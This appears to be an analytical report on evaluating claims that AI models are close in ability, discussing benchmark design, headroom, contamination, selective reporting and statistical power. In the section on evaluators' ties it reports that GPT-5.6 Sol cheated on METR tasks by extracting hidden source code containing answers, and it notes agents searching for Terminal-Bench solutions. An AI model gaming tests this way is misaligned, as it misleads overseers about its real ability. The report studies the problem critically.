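Artificial Analysis did find one clear weakness. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Opus 5 trailed Fable 5 and had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, which also include those it declines to answer. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 50% means it answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, while a rate of 36% would mean about 14 wrong answers.

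The Decoder gives no hallucination rate for Fable 5, so this result doesn't show how the two models compare. But it matters to anyone who would use Opus 5 for research without checking its facts. Anthropic doesn't mention the result in its announcement, but acknowledges in the system card that Opus 5 hallucinates slightly more than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall.

The independent results support the claim that Opus 5 is, on average, close to Fable 5 in coding and on academic questions. They don't cover laboratory science. Nobody has published task-by-task results for the two models, so a company can't tell how many of the jobs that Fable 5 does well would fail after a switch to Opus 5.

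### GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 at a fifth of the list price of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI made a more modest claim than Anthropic had, writing in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that the most demanding projects "still call for Astra's full depth". Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, also described Sol as the less powerful model.

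OpenAI claimed that Sol was "approaching Astra-level reliability" on factual accuracy, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). In OpenAI's test, Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used real conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, which makes it more realistic than a quiz, but it is internal to OpenAI, so nobody else can rerun it.

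Most of OpenAI's other comparisons were with Anthropic's models. For example, Sol scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, 1.1 points below Fable 5, at about 80% lower cost. These comparisons don't show how far Sol is from Astra.

Independent results a week later showed a clear gap. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) places GPT-6 Sol 5 points below Astra on the Intelligence Index and only 1 point above GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol also scored 5 points below Astra on a separate index of coding agents. It cost about a third as much per task as Astra ($1.05 against $3.26), so it may still have been the better buy for many customers.

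The size of this gap depends on the version of the index. When Astra came out in early September, Artificial Analysis gave it and GPT-5.6 Sol 61 points each (quoted in Willison, 2026). By the end of the month, they were 6 points apart, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index.

OpenAI made a much stronger claim for GPT-6.1 Sol, which replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* has the heading "Near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price". The text below it limits the claim to agentic coding (programming in which the model works through many steps by itself), computer use and professional work, a list that does not include science.

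Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.1 Sol 1 point below Astra on the Intelligence Index and 2 points below on the coding index, with both models at max effort. The price claim also held up well. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task, which is 22% of Astra's cost. Opus 5, however, saved less per task than expected from its list price.

These results are good evidence that the models are close on average and in coding, but they don't settle the question of factual reliability. GPT-6.1 Sol had a hallucination rate of 54% on AA-Omniscience, down from 60% for GPT-6 Sol. Artificial Analysis used obscure factual questions and OpenAI used flagged conversations, so their results could differ without either being wrong.

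### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash against two American models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, the candidate model, on 9 September 2026. The reference models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, come from other developers. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives V4.1-Flash's off-peak price as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 and $20 at the time, and Opus 5 cost $5 and $25. According to the article's headline, V4.1-Flash's benchmarks eclipse both models. Its summary is more cautious, with early third-party evidence supporting a case about price and performance rather than "a clean intelligence lead".

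DeepSeek's main chart compares V4.1-Flash with its rivals on agentic benchmarks, in which models use tools over many steps, but the model's results were mixed even on these. At launch it scored 31.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, according to DeepSeek figures in vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web (2026). On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8%, almost 20 points below Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.

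Comparing scores from different developers is risky because each may have used its own harness and settings. That alone could explain a 6-point difference but probably not a 20-point one, so the claim that V4.1-Flash matches Opus 5 should not extend to difficult academic questions.

On 17 October DeepSeek published new weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for V4.1-Flash. It reported that the update raised the model's score to 42.3% on Terminal-Bench, above OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and to 42.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. A claim about "V4.1-Flash" can therefore be false for the September version and true for the October one. Both versions can still be downloaded, so anyone with enough hardware can test the model DeepSeek described at launch. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can test an old version only if the company keeps it running.

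The nearest independent comparison is of V4.1-Flash's predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives DeepSeek's July model an Intelligence Index score of 52, at a cost of $0.11 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 61. V4.1-Flash would have to score 9 points higher than the July model to match GPT-5.6 Sol. It might, but so far the evidence that it is close comes mostly from DeepSeek.

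DeepSeek's model card is unusual in including something like an equivalence margin. For base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, it treats scores within 0.3 points of each other as equivalent. This margin is far below the sampling error of most benchmarks, so it can simplify a results table but can't show that two models are equally good.

### Do developers report their scores accurately?

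Epoch AI tested this by comparing published scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it chose the best model it had tested. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
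| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The largest difference between developers' scores and the independent reruns was 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

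But the test could not have detected mild exaggeration. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be significant. Only three of the eight pairs (GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3) would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin and Epoch AI's standard errors. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed. The other seven developers published their own scores, and six of those were slightly higher than Epoch AI's. That could be luck, since a fair coin tossed seven times comes up heads at least six times in 6% of cases.

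Small errors matter more for a claim that two models are close than for a single score. In the published figures, Opus 4.1 led DeepSeek R1 by 3.4 points, but in Epoch AI's runs it led by 1.5. Two models from one developer may be easier to compare, because the same team probably tests both in the same way and many of the errors cancel. Epoch AI's sample has no such pair, so it can't show how often errors cancel.

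GPQA is also one of the easier benchmarks to repeat because its questions are multiple-choice. Results on long tasks with tools can vary more. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, where a model must meet every criterion to pass a task, Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 23.6%. Harvey, the legal AI company that created the benchmark, got 11.7% on tasks it had kept private. Opus 5 met about 94% of individual criteria in both tests, but missing one more criterion on some tasks is enough to halve the pass rate.

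### How accurate scores can still mislead

Suppose a candidate model and the model it is compared with are equally good, and a developer tests both on 20 benchmarks. The measured gap on each benchmark has a standard error of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the ten benchmarks on which the candidate did best relative to the other model, the candidate will lead by an average of about 2.3 points, even though every published score is accurate.

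The choice of tests can affect how the models compare. Outside health and life sciences, Anthropic's system card reports scores for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on six tests that are not in the summary table. They cover charts, office documents, computer-aided design, software tools and rebuilding programs from scratch. Mythos 5 leads in seven of the 11 results and Opus 5 in three, with one tie. Many of the gaps are small, and Anthropic may have left the tests out simply because it had no scores for Fable 5. But a reader who saw only these results would probably think Opus 5 was slightly behind.

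The version of a benchmark can matter just as much. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version of its coding test, with larger tasks and stricter standards. SWE-2 was 4.6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and 21.6 points behind on version 2.0. Someone who called the two models close based on version 1.1 would have been wrong, even though the scores were accurate.

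Developers also choose which rival models to compare their own with. In the GPT-6 Sol announcement, OpenAI compared Sol with Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, with the older Fable 5 on DeepSWE and with Opus 5 on several other tests. Scores may not have been available for every model on every benchmark, but beating or matching a different rival on each test is easier than matching the same rival on all of them.

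Developers also choose which effort settings to compare. On an offline version of OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported 60.5% for GPT-6 Sol at its second-highest effort setting and 60.3% for Opus 5 at medium effort. This comparison fairly shows that Sol can reach a similar score for about 80% less money, but it doesn't show that Sol matches Opus 5 at its best.

The scoring rule can reverse a result. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical conversations, Opus 5 scored 73.4% and Mythos 5 scored 70.3% before a penalty for long answers. With the penalty, Opus 5 fell to 59.8% and Mythos 5 to 66.0%. Anthropic used the adjusted scores in its summary table even though they made its new model, Opus 5, look worse, so reporting choices don't always favor the developer.

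An outsider who reruns the published benchmarks will catch false scores but not a biased selection of benchmarks. The outsider has to choose the tests to catch that. The indexes from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI are useful because the developer doesn't choose their tests, though it can still decide which index to quote.

### Government comparisons

Governments have some advantages as evaluators because they do not sell models and can sometimes test them before release. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's hacking ability in simulated networks and examined its alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. These tests assess how dangerous the model is, so they do not check the claim that Opus 5 is close to Fable 5 in coding or office work.

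In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

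All of those models are older than V4.1-Flash, so the results cannot confirm or refute DeepSeek's newer claim. CAISI sells no models, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. That is a reason to check whether its methods are published and whether other evaluators agree, as with a private company.

### Testimonials and the evaluators' own ties

Anthropic's announcement includes 24 statements from customers who tried Opus 5 early, but only two mention Fable 5. One customer says Opus 5 approaches Fable 5's level on FrontierCode and praises its work in Devin, Cognition's coding agent. The other says it is just under Fable 5 on CursorBench and looks forward to its use in Cursor. Anthropic already cites both benchmarks, so these statements add little new evidence.

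About half of the statements compare Opus 5 with an older Opus model. The statements may well be honest, but Anthropic chose them, and the company doesn't say how many customers tried the model or how many were disappointed. Companies that build products on these models also have reasons to stay on good terms with several developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a testimonial praising that model's work in Devin too.

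Testimonials are more useful for suggesting what to test. One customer describes Opus 5 as much less variable from run to run, and another says it stood by its objection to a bad design after the user insisted. Average scores would not show either quality. A buyer could check the variability by giving each model the same jobs several times.

Independent evaluators also have ties to developers or interests of their own. Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to test Opus 5 before its release. Cognition needs good models for Devin and has an interest in showing which kinds of coding remain difficult. Epoch AI is a nonprofit, but OpenAI funded the creation of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and later reported that Astra scored 98% on it. None of this shows that the evaluators' results are wrong. Early access also benefits buyers, who can see outside results on the day a model comes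 out.

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR still reported that it detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

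## Automatically scored tests of coding and science

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended on how METR counted answers that the model had found instead of working out. Any automatically scored test can have this problem, because the scoring program usually checks only what the model submits. Such tests are still the easiest evidence to repeat, and most claims about coding and science rely on them. But a small gap between two models' benchmark scores supports the claim that they are close only if a real difference between them would have produced a larger gap.

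### What a benchmark needs

The most basic requirement for a benchmark is headroom. One check is whether it separates the reference model from an older model that nobody considers its equal, such as Opus 4.8 when the reference is Fable 5. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 score about the same, a small gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is very little evidence that Opus 5 is close to Fable 5.

A benchmark also needs enough tasks, since with a few dozen of them chance alone can produce a gap of ten points.

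The tasks should be new to both models. A model may have trained on the tasks or their answers (contamination), or it may look them up during the test if it has internet access. Either problem tends to make the models look closer in ability than they are, because a weak model can copy an answer as well as a strong one. Contamination can also favor the candidate, which is often newer than the reference model and may have trained on more recent web pages.

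Scoring errors usually shrink the gap too. Suppose a test rejects a share *r* of correct solutions and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones. A model that truly solves a share *p* of the tasks then scores

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

and the measured gap between two models is their true gap multiplied by (1 − *r* − *f*). If both error rates are 10%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. This assumes that the errors affect both models equally. If one model often writes correct but unusual code that the tests reject, the measured gap could be wrong in either direction.

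The tasks in a test have to resemble the work named in the claim. Even a long physics quiz can't show that a model is good at running experiments.

### Coding

SWE-bench Verified used to be the standard evidence of coding ability. The model gets a real issue from an open-source project and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and a program runs tests on the result. Human engineers checked that each of the 500 problems was solvable. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives Fable 5 a score of 95%, so a better model could solve at most about 25 more problems.

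*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of scoring error in SWE-bench Verified and similar benchmarks. Some tests cover too little and accept wrong solutions, while others reject correct solutions because they require an exact error message or function name that the task never mentioned. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition and were introducing a rival benchmark, so they had a reason to emphasize these flaws. But they also cite METR's experiments, in which high-scoring models often wrote patches that the projects' maintainers would not have accepted.

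Contamination is a risk because the original fixes are public. Anthropic screens its results for memorized solutions and says SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, has less public leakage of the answers. A screen is more likely to catch a copied patch than a vague memory of which file needed changing. Even without contamination, SWE-bench Verified would be a poor test of closeness because scores have so little room left to rise.

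**FrontierCode 2.0** measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. For the first version, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The task instructions were about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the model had to infer more of what the maintainer wanted.

In one task, the model must send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program printed the same text either way, so the patch would have passed a test of the program's output. The maintainer counted it as a failure because if someone later changed where the new function sends its output, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place.

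The maintainers divided their criteria into blocking ones, which a patch must meet, and non-blocking ones, such as readability. Programs check behavior, formatting and the size of the change, while a language model judges style. The model under test often has to write its own tests, and the grader runs these on the original, broken code to check that they fail. Each task's author also tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a valid alternative to see whether the grader would reject it. Lu and colleagues report that the rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower than on SWE-bench Pro.

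Version 2.0 has 132 tasks. Under Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a patch scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion. Otherwise it scores 70%, plus up to 30% more depending on how well it meets the non-blocking criteria. An average score of 40% could therefore come from a model that meets every criterion in 40% of its attempts, or from one that meets only the blocking criteria in 57% of them. A buyer who mainly wants working patches should compare pass rates, if available, as well as scores.

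Cognition keeps the tasks private, but they come from public projects and the models have internet access. A scanner therefore gives zero to any attempt that fetched the original fix, and a language model reviews less clear cases. Because the tasks are private, outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes.

**Terminal-Bench 4.0** has 66 tasks that a model completes by typing commands on a computer. It is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3.0, which was called FrontierBench when Anthropic used it to compare Opus 5 with Fable 5. The model has up to eight hours per task. When it finishes, the test system copies its files to a separate environment, where a program checks whether it passed, with no partial credit.

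The tasks go well beyond programming. The Terminal-Bench team says the files that models had to produce for version 3.0 included database snapshots, mathematical proofs, mechanical designs and musical scores. This makes the benchmark good evidence about long technical work at a computer, but weaker evidence than FrontierCode about everyday software development.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is not saturated. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* showed Kimi K3.1 Pro in first place with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%, so even the top model missed about a third of the maximum score. The Terminal-Bench team found that refusals caused many of the remaining errors, so some models may be unable to earn part of that third. The benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but it has too few tasks to rank the leaders, since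 first and third place are only 3.1 points apart, or about two tasks.

The Terminal-Bench team considers a task saturated when every model in the latest generation of every model family solves it in all five attempts. Between versions 3.0 and 4.0, the team removed two saturated tasks, two whose solutions had become public, two that models refused and two with other unresolved problems.

Headroom on these tests may not last long. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best models scored below 65% on version 2.0, released in November 2025. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had scored 88% on version 2.1. Some of the increase came from repairs to the test. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points. The ranking of the 19 agents tested hardly changed (the rank correlation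 was 0.958). This is more reassuring for claims about which model is better than for claims about closeness, because the gap between two models can change by several points without changing their order.

Because the tasks are public, a model can also search for the answers. The Terminal-Bench team found agents doing this on version 2.0 and began scoring such attempts as zero. Artificial Analysis has a language model read the full record of every passing attempt to check for this. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its score.

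Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Opus 5 at 53.9%, Fable 5 at 44.5% and Opus 4.8 at 23.6%. The test clearly separates Fable 5 from Opus 4.8, so it passes the check for headroom. It gives no evidence that Opus 5 is worse than Fable 5 at this kind of work.

### Science

A claim that a model is close "in science" could refer to recalling facts, solving problems or carrying out research. A model that can name the enzyme that cuts a particular DNA sequence may be unable to work out an unfamiliar reaction, and one that can solve a textbook problem may be unable to clean up noisy telescope data.

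GPQA Diamond mostly tests problem solving. Experts with PhDs score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, missing about 12 of the 198 questions. Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated and plans to stop reporting it.

**HLE-Diamond** is a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Half of them test knowledge and half test reasoning, so a tester can report separate gaps for recall and for problem solving. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and a language model checks whether each one matches the official answer. The set is the largest of the current science tests described here, but its questions are public, so models may have been trained on them. The short final answers also don't show how a model reached them.

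**CritPt v2** tests research-level problem solving in physics. It has 70 challenges, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses the 40 hardest. Answers can be numbers, formulas or Python code, which makes guessing much harder than on a multiple-choice test. The models can run code but have no internet access. An official server grades the answers, so the solutions stay private. On the original version, Mythos 5 scored 28.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 20.9%. A gap of that size would be hard to tell from chance on 40 challenges, even though the test leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

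**Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1** comes closest to testing research itself. Scientists proposed 920 tasks based on their own work, and 70 passed review. In one, the model must use satellite images and a written protocol to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. In another, it must prove a mathematical inequality in a language that a computer can check. Programs grade the analyses, simulations and proofs.

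Even these tasks leave out hypothesis generation and literature review, which the Terminal-Bench team excluded in its call for contributions because a program can't grade them objectively. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can complete research that somebody else has planned. The nearest evidence on hypotheses is a blind comparison in which Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. That comparison relied on the developer's own staff, and a program can't rerun it.

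Terminal-Bench-Science compares Opus 5 with Fable 5 on scientific work, which Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 did not do. When the benchmark came out in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team measured Opus 5 at 30.0%, Fable 5 at 21.4% and Opus 4.8 at 10.5%. The team had chosen tasks that were difficult for the newest models, including Opus 5. This probably lowered Opus 5's score more than Fable 5's, so Opus 5's real lead could be larger.

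Fable 5's safety filters for biology and chemistry may also have lowered its score. It scored 17.5% in the life sciences, against 29.8% for Opus 5. In mathematics, where the filters should matter less, Fable 5 led by 33.3% to 25.5%. But there are only 17 mathematics tasks with three attempts each, so the lead is four attempts out of 51.

The published error margins are too small for a comparison of this kind. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* gives Opus 5's score as 30% ± 3.2. The 3.2 points are the standard error for 210 independent attempts, but Opus 5 made three attempts at each of 70 tasks. If it got the same result every time it tried a given task, the standard error would be 5.5 points. The correct figure is somewhere between 3.2 and 5.5. Without task-by-task results, we can only say that Opus 5's lead of 8.6 points over Fable 5 is between about 1.2 and 2 standard errors, which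 is suggestive but not conclusive.

By October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1% on the same 70 tasks, reducing the benchmark's headroom from 70 percentage points in August to 32.

### Two scores from Humanity's Last Exam

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Artificial Analysis measured the cheaper Opus 5.5 at 68% on HLE-Diamond, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). These are different tests, so the six-point difference between the scores doesn't show how far Opus 5.5 is behind Fable 5.2.

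The first score is for the original exam of 2,500 questions, and the second is for the revised set of 1,000. Revision can make a test easier, by removing questions with wrong official answers, or harder, by removing questions that most models get right. Readers therefore can't compare the two scores without knowing how the same model does on both versions.

Fable 5.2 was also tested with tools, while Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without them. Tools raised Mythos 5's score on the original exam from 59.0% to 64.5%, and Opus 5's from 56.3% to 64.7%. These gains of 5.5 and 8.4 points are about as large as the apparent gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

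Scores can also depend on which web pages a model can open, because the exam's questions and answers have spread across the internet. For the Fable 5 generation, Anthropic blocked web addresses that matched any of more than 40 patterns. The blocked pages included copies of the dataset, papers that quote it and a Hacker News discussion. A tester who blocked fewer pages could get a higher score from the same model.

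The scores also come from different testers. For Opus 5 and Fable 5 without tools, Anthropic's scores on the original exam were about three points higher than Artificial Analysis's. Opus 5.5 could therefore be more than six points behind Fable 5.2, level with it, or ahead. To find out, one tester would have to give both models the same questions with the same tools, and preferably report the knowledge and reasoning halves separately.

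### How headroom changes a gap

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 show how much the apparent gap between two models can depend on the test. Anthropic's system card gives both models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Diamond, which consists of the 50 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode. The figures usually quoted for Diamond, 29.3% and 13.4%, are quality scores that include partial credit. The pass rates, which are the right figures for calculating failure rates and odds, are 30.2% and 14.5%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) adds a coding test on which both models scored nearer the middle of the scale.

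The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a model that solves 80% of tasks has odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points | Opus 4.8's failures per Fable 5 failure | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0 | 88.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
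| SWE-bench Pro | 80.0 | 69.2 | 10.8 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| APEX-SWE | 65.5 | 45.3 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| FrontierCode Diamond | 30.2 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 1.2 | 0.94 |

The models' scores are closest in percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, but their failure rates differ by the largest ratio there, with Opus 4.8 failing more than twice as often as Fable 5. On Diamond, Opus 4.8 fails only 1.2 times as often, although Fable 5 passes twice as many tasks.

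Log-odds are useful for comparing benchmarks of different difficulty. In a common statistical model of exams, a test-taker's log-odds on a question equal their ability minus the question's difficulty, so the log-odds gap between two test-takers is the same on easy and hard questions. A gap of 0.9 would be 21 percentage points if the weaker model scored 50%, but less than 2 if it scored 97%.

By this measure, Fable 5's lead is similar on three of the four tests and smaller on SWE-bench Pro. Even these differences may be noise, because Diamond has only 50 tasks and the standard error of its log-odds gap could be as large as 0.5.

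Log-odds don't make a saturated benchmark reliable, because a few faulty questions can change the gap too much when scores are near the top of the scale. If 10 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were impossible to pass, the log-odds gap on the other 490 would be 1.21 instead of 0.89. If one of Diamond's 50 tasks were impossible, the gap there would hardly change.

Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. The gap in points is much larger on Diamond than on SWE-bench Verified, which seems to support this, but the gap in log-odds shows no clear trend. Most of the increase in points could therefore come from Diamond leaving more room for scores to differ.

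Terminal-Bench is better evidence for Anthropic's statement. The Terminal-Bench team found that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 (83.8% to 78.9%) and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0 (33.8% to 21.1%). The log-odds gap doubled, from 0.32 to 0.65. If it had stayed at 0.32, Fable 5 would have led by only about 6 points on version 3.0. The greater room for improvement on version 3.0 therefore can't explain most of the increase in Fable 5's lead, so Fable 5 probably has a larger advantage on the harder tasks.

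### The tests compared

The last column of the table below gives the smallest true gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, with one attempt per task. The gaps are calculated for two models whose results differ on one task in five, or one in ten on the two saturated benchmarks, which have fewer tasks left on which models could differ. Averaging several attempts per task would make these gaps smaller. To show that two equally good models are close, a tester would need a margin slightly larger than the gap in the table.

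HLE-Diamond is the only unsaturated test here that can detect a gap of 5 points, and its questions are public. The two private tests are too small to detect a gap of that size. A developer claiming that two models are within 5 points of each other in coding would need several hundred more private tasks than FrontierCode has.

| Domain | Benchmark | Tasks | Privacy | Headroom | Smallest detectable gap |
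|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Public | 4 points | 4 points |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Private | 47 points on the easier version 1.1 (July 2026) | 11 points |
| Coding and other technical work | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Public | 33 points | 15 points |
| Science: problem solving | GPQA Diamond | 198 | Public | 6 points | 6 points |
| Science: recall and problem solving | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | Public | 32 points above Opus 5.5 | 4 points |
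| Science: problem solving | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | Private | 71 points on the original version (June 2026) | 20 points |
| Science: carrying out research | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | Public | 32 points | 15 points |

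## Knowledge work judged by people, rubrics and head-to-head comparison

A program can check whether a code patch works, but not whether a client would accept a report. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, includes a task in which the model prepares a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, following World Health Organization standards that it must find online. A program could check the total, but probably not whether the model applied the right standards or whether the buyer could follow the spreadsheet. Two good quotes may also look very different, so there is no single correct file to compare them with.

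A program can grade some office work, such as updating customer records. On AutomationBench, where Opus 5 completed more tasks than Fable 5, a program checks only the data the model leaves in the simulated company, not its reply, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. When the task is to write a report or a legal draft, the reply is the product, so a person or another model has to judge it.

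A judge can compare a model's work with a professional's, check it against a rubric, or compare it with another model's work on the same task. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, which are in the table below.

| Benchmark | Made by | Tasks | Kind of work | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | 1,320 | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Experts compare the model's work with a professional's |
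| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 240 | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Experts compare the model's work with a professional's |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 480 | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | A model checks a rubric |
| GDPval-AA | Artificial Analysis | 220 | GDPval's public tasks | A model compares two models' work |
| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | 91 | Four simulated office projects | Rubric and head-to-head comparison |

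### Comparison with a professional's work

For GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations from them in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, and each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For each task, a professional and a model each produce a result, and expert judges choose the better one or call it a tie.

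How ties are counted can decide whether two models look close. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score on GDPval. It won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its extra-high effort setting won 50% and tied 21%. The two models are 3 points apart (74% against 71%) if a tie counts as a success, 6.5 points apart if it counts as half a win, and 10 points apart if only wins count.

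These scores compare each model with the professional, not with the other model. Two models that beat the professional nearly every time would have almost the same score, even if one produced much better work.

A high score is also weaker evidence of everyday usefulness than it seems. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that models caught up with GDPval's professionals soon after its release, while AI's economic effects remained small. Brand and Burnham note that the model gets exactly the files it needs and cannot ask the client questions. Two models could perform similarly under these conditions but differ more in an office where much of the work is finding out what the client wants.

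The Remote Labor Index uses real projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. The projects took 29 hours on average and cost the client about $600. The index's main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which judges consider the model's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, or 38, 20 and 15 of the 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

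In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different shape of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than the other two models' rings, but the Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

The unpaired formula gives a standard error of about 3 points for Fable 5's 7.5-point lead over Opus 4.8, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But Fable 5's larger budget may explain part of it. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and the other models only $50, because Fable 5 costs more per token and would otherwise have hit the limit too often. They also found that a larger budget can improve the work, since a second agent criticizes each draft and the model revises until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out.

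Very low scores can make models look close for the same reason that very high ones do. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only 2 points, but it completed a third more projects. With an equivalence margin of 5 points, a model that completed nine projects could count as close to Opus 4.8, which completed 20. The results do not include Opus 5, so they can't be used to test Anthropic's claim about it.

### Rubrics

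A rubric splits the grading of an answer into many small checks. In one APEX-Agents task, the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the European Union's privacy law. The folder it works from also contains files about an unrelated client. A language model then checks whether the answer contains the facts on a list. This is easier to do consistently than choosing between two long memos, but the rubric can miss anything its author didn't think of. Mercor has published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks, so newer models may have trained on them. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

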